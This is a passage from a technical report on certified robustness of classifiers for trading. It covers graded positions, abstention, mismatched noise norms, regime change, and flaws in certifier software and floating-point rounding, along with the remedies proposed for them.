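In this report's first example, a perturbation of size 0.022 moved the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ from 0.04 to −0.06. If "buy" means holding 1,000 shares and "sell" means being short 1,000, this small change causes a trade of 2,000 shares. Lowering the Lipschitz constant makes such flips rarer but cannot eliminate them, because any classifier that uses more than one class has inputs close to a boundary.

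The jump disappears if the position varies continuously with the score. Suppose the trader sets the position to 2,000 shares times the score, up to a limit of 1,000 shares in either direction. The position then moves from 80 to −120 shares, a trade of 200 shares. The score has a Lipschitz constant of 5, so the position has a constant of at most 10,000 shares per unit of input, and a perturbation of size 0.022 can change it by at most about 224 shares.

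But a graded position also changes with any noise in the score. Suppose independent measurement errors give the score a standard deviation of 0.035, and the trader adjusts the position every second. Noise alone then causes an average adjustment of about 79 shares. If the stock costs $100 and each trade costs half of a 2 bp spread, this wastes 79 cents a second, or about $18,500 a day, on a position that never exceeds $100,000. Trading only when the target is at least 200 shares away from the current holding would avoid most of this cost. The position would then jump again, though usually by about 200 shares instead of 2,000.

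Another option is to abstain from trading when the certificate is too small. Brau and colleagues describe GloRo, a 2021 method that adds an "abstain" class. The score of this class is the second-highest score plus √2 · L · ε, where ε is the perturbation size the user wants to tolerate. In the earlier example with scores of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and L = 1, the abstention score for ε = 0.2 is 0.98, which is below 1.2, so the model predicts "up". For ε = 0.4, it is 1.27, which is above 1.2, so the model abstains.

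If two inputs are within ε of each other and the model doesn't abstain on either, it must give both the same class. A measurement error of up to ε can therefore cancel a trade but cannot turn a purchase into a sale. The boundary between trading and abstaining is still abrupt, and a trader with an open position must decide whether abstaining means keeping the position or closing it, which is itself a full-sized trade.

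### When the norm does not match the noise

A certified radius is useful only if realistic errors are small in the chosen norm. Suppose a score is the sum of 100 features divided by 10, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 in the l2 norm. If each feature has an independent error of about 0.01, the score is typically off by 0.01. If one bad price raises all 100 features by 0.01, the score is off by 0.1. The Lipschitz inequality still holds, because the shared error has an l2 norm of 0.1. But an engineer who considers errors one feature at a time may think a certified radius of 0.05 is generous, even though it covers errors of 0.01 only if they affect fewer than 25 features at once.

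The l2 norm also weights all directions equally, but correlated noise is larger in some directions than in others. If the errors in two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the error in the sum of the features has a standard deviation of 1.95, and the error in their difference has one of 0.45. The sum and the difference both have an l2 Lipschitz constant of 1.41. We can instead measure a perturbation δ by the length of Σ^(−1/2)δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The Lipschitz constant in this norm is the largest value of √(gᵀΣg), where g is the gradient, so it is 1.95 for the sum and 0.45 for the difference. This method requires a good estimate of the covariances, and it fails if the noise has infinite variance.

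*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* applies a similar idea to randomised smoothing by shaping the added noise to follow plausible variations in the data. On the face photographs, this preserved certificates for both smiling and unsmiling faces at higher noise levels than noise of equal strength in every direction did.

Some harmless input changes are far too large for any norm-based certificate to cover. In the order-book example, a single new share can shift every later level of the list and produce an l2 change of 107. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids norms by certifying along one meaningful change, such as gradually altering one property of an image. The method solves for every point along that change where two class scores are equal. The predicted class cannot change between neighbouring points of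 this kind.

This could work for timing errors in a market model. Suppose a linear classifier takes interpolated volume bins as input, and its top two scores differ by 0.06. If delaying one trade shrinks that gap by 0.002 per millisecond and no third class overtakes, the prediction stays the same for any delay below 30 ms, however much the features change.

Conversely, important changes can be small. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified robust accuracy of 87% against changes of up to 0.4 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They looked for changes within this limit that turned one digit into another. Their automated method found the image of a different digit that was nearest after small shifts and rotations, then copied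 parts of the difference into the original. They also made some changes by hand.

People then labelled the results. The classifier agreed with them on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits. The certificates were valid, but they guaranteed the classifier's original answer on images that now showed different digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places inputs closer to others of their own class than to inputs of other classes is as hard as the classification task itself, because such a distance would allow perfect classification by the nearest labelled example.

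A market model can have the same fault. The earlier certified radius of 0.354 standard deviations is about 5 bp for a five-minute return. It covers a bounce of 2 bp, but it also guarantees that the prediction will stay the same after a real price change of 5 bp in the last second, which is six times the usual movement. Mid-prices usually contain less bounce than trade prices, so a feature based on them needs a smaller tolerance, and the model can then respond to smaller real changes.

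*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates based on norms such as l1, l2 and l-infinity, arguing that small norm-bounded changes are a realistic threat and that, under mild assumptions about the data, some Lipschitz function is both perfectly accurate and robust. Those assumptions are more plausible for photographs than for short-term returns.

### When the market changes

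A change of market regime is rarely a small perturbation. Suppose a model's input is 60 returns, each divided by the usual standard deviation, and volatility quadruples. Multiplying every return by four moves a typical input by about 23 in the l2 norm, or 65 times the certified radius of 0.354.

A bounded Lipschitz constant also does not protect against changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. If high values of order imbalance used to precede price rises and now precede falls, the correct forecast for an imbalance of 0.5 has changed, but a smooth model will still give its old answer. A trading firm therefore also needs to monitor recent forecast errors, retrain the model and limit losses independently of it.

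### Errors in the certifier

The program that produces a certificate may contain mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the reference software for GloRo.

The program's most serious flaw was in its power iteration, which rescales a vector to length 1 at each step. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 0.000000001 to the vector's length before dividing. This is harmless for ordinary weights. But for a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the vector's length after each multiplication is at most 0.0000000001, so the added number is at least ten times larger. The vector shrinks about tenfold at every step, and the final estimate of the layer's constant is too low.

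To exploit the flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The software reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of those images.

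The second flaw was that the program certified a prediction at any radius if all of the network's scores were equal, even though the input lay exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the network can search for such inputs by gradient descent. The third flaw was that, when weights were extremely small, rounding led the program to calculate a Lipschitz constant of zero and certify everything.

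Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a program against a mathematical specification. The new program uses Gram iteration, which approaches each layer's constant from above, and fractions instead of rounded decimals. For a digit classifier trained in the normal way, it certified 95.74% of predictions at a radius of 0.3, and the flawed software certified 95.76%. The flaws therefore had little effect on honestly trained networks, but they would matter to a firm that bought a model along with its certificate.

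The exact calculations took 19 hours to bound the constants of a CIFAR-10 network. The verified program also handles only simple ReLU networks without biases, and its proof assumes that the network itself computes without rounding.

### Rounding in the network

Real networks do round. The common 32-bit format, float32, stores about seven significant digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in this format and 1 in the 64-bit format. The same effect can distort market timestamps, because the number of seconds since 1970 is now about 1.8 billion, and float32 can store numbers of that size only in steps of 128. A program that converts two timestamps to float32 before subtracting them loses nearly all information about the time between trades, so it should subtract before converting.

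Rounding makes a network's output jump by small fixed amounts, even between arbitrarily close inputs, so the network as executed has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) found inputs for which rounding error made the guarantees of two verifiers false. Lipschitz certificates are more conservative than those verifiers, but it was unclear whether they were conservative enough to cover the rounding error.

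Murray tested this on the verified certifier. For normally trained networks, false certificates existed only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are too small to matter, and a search at the usual radii found none. Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, these changes cancel almost completely and leave the Lipschitz bound unchanged. In float32, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the neurons' values.

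The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to networks for clothing images and CIFAR-10 produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The search could have missed some, so these counts are minimums.

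Murray's remedy subtracts a bound on the rounding error from the margin. For each rival class, it requires

m − K·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where m is the margin over that class as the network computed it, and K is the Lipschitz constant of the score difference in exact arithmetic. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the received input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. The proof goes from the computed margin to the exact one at the received input, uses the Lipschitz inequality to reach the other input, and then returns to the computed margin there. With m = 0.5, K = 1.41 and ε = 0.3, about 0.08 remains to cover both rounding errors.

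The method calculates rounding error layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm and adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. A tighter version also runs the network once in 64-bit arithmetic and measures the difference. The table gives certified robust accuracy.

| Data | Radius | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurement |
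|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing images | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| Particle physics | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |

The method rejected every known false certificate and took 2 to 16 milliseconds to certify one prediction. The loss was largest on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are long vectors relative to the certified radius, and longer inputs produce more rounding error. Standardised market features are closer to the particle-physics data, where the loss was small. But the method certified nothing in the 16-bit format, so a firm that used 16-bit numbers to speed up its model would lose its certificates.

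Rounding also depends on the order of calculations, and graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that behaved normally in most settings but misclassified inputs under a particular order or precision, and every verifier they tested missed this. Murray's error bound holds for any order of addition, although the computer-checked proof covers only one. The bound does not cover specialised hardware that combines several operations into one, and the program that applies the method is not formally verified.

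*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) checks the network's actual C code, which includes these details, but existing tools cannot yet handle networks of realistic size. Its benchmark of problems with known answers helped developers remove most wrong verdicts from their tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes another benchmark, SoundnessBench, in which every problem has a counterexample, though some counterexamples are hard for ordinary attacks to find. A verifier that declares any of these networks safe almost certainly has a bug. A trading firm could test its own certifier this way on models with known harmful perturbations, using the same hardware and number format as in live trading.
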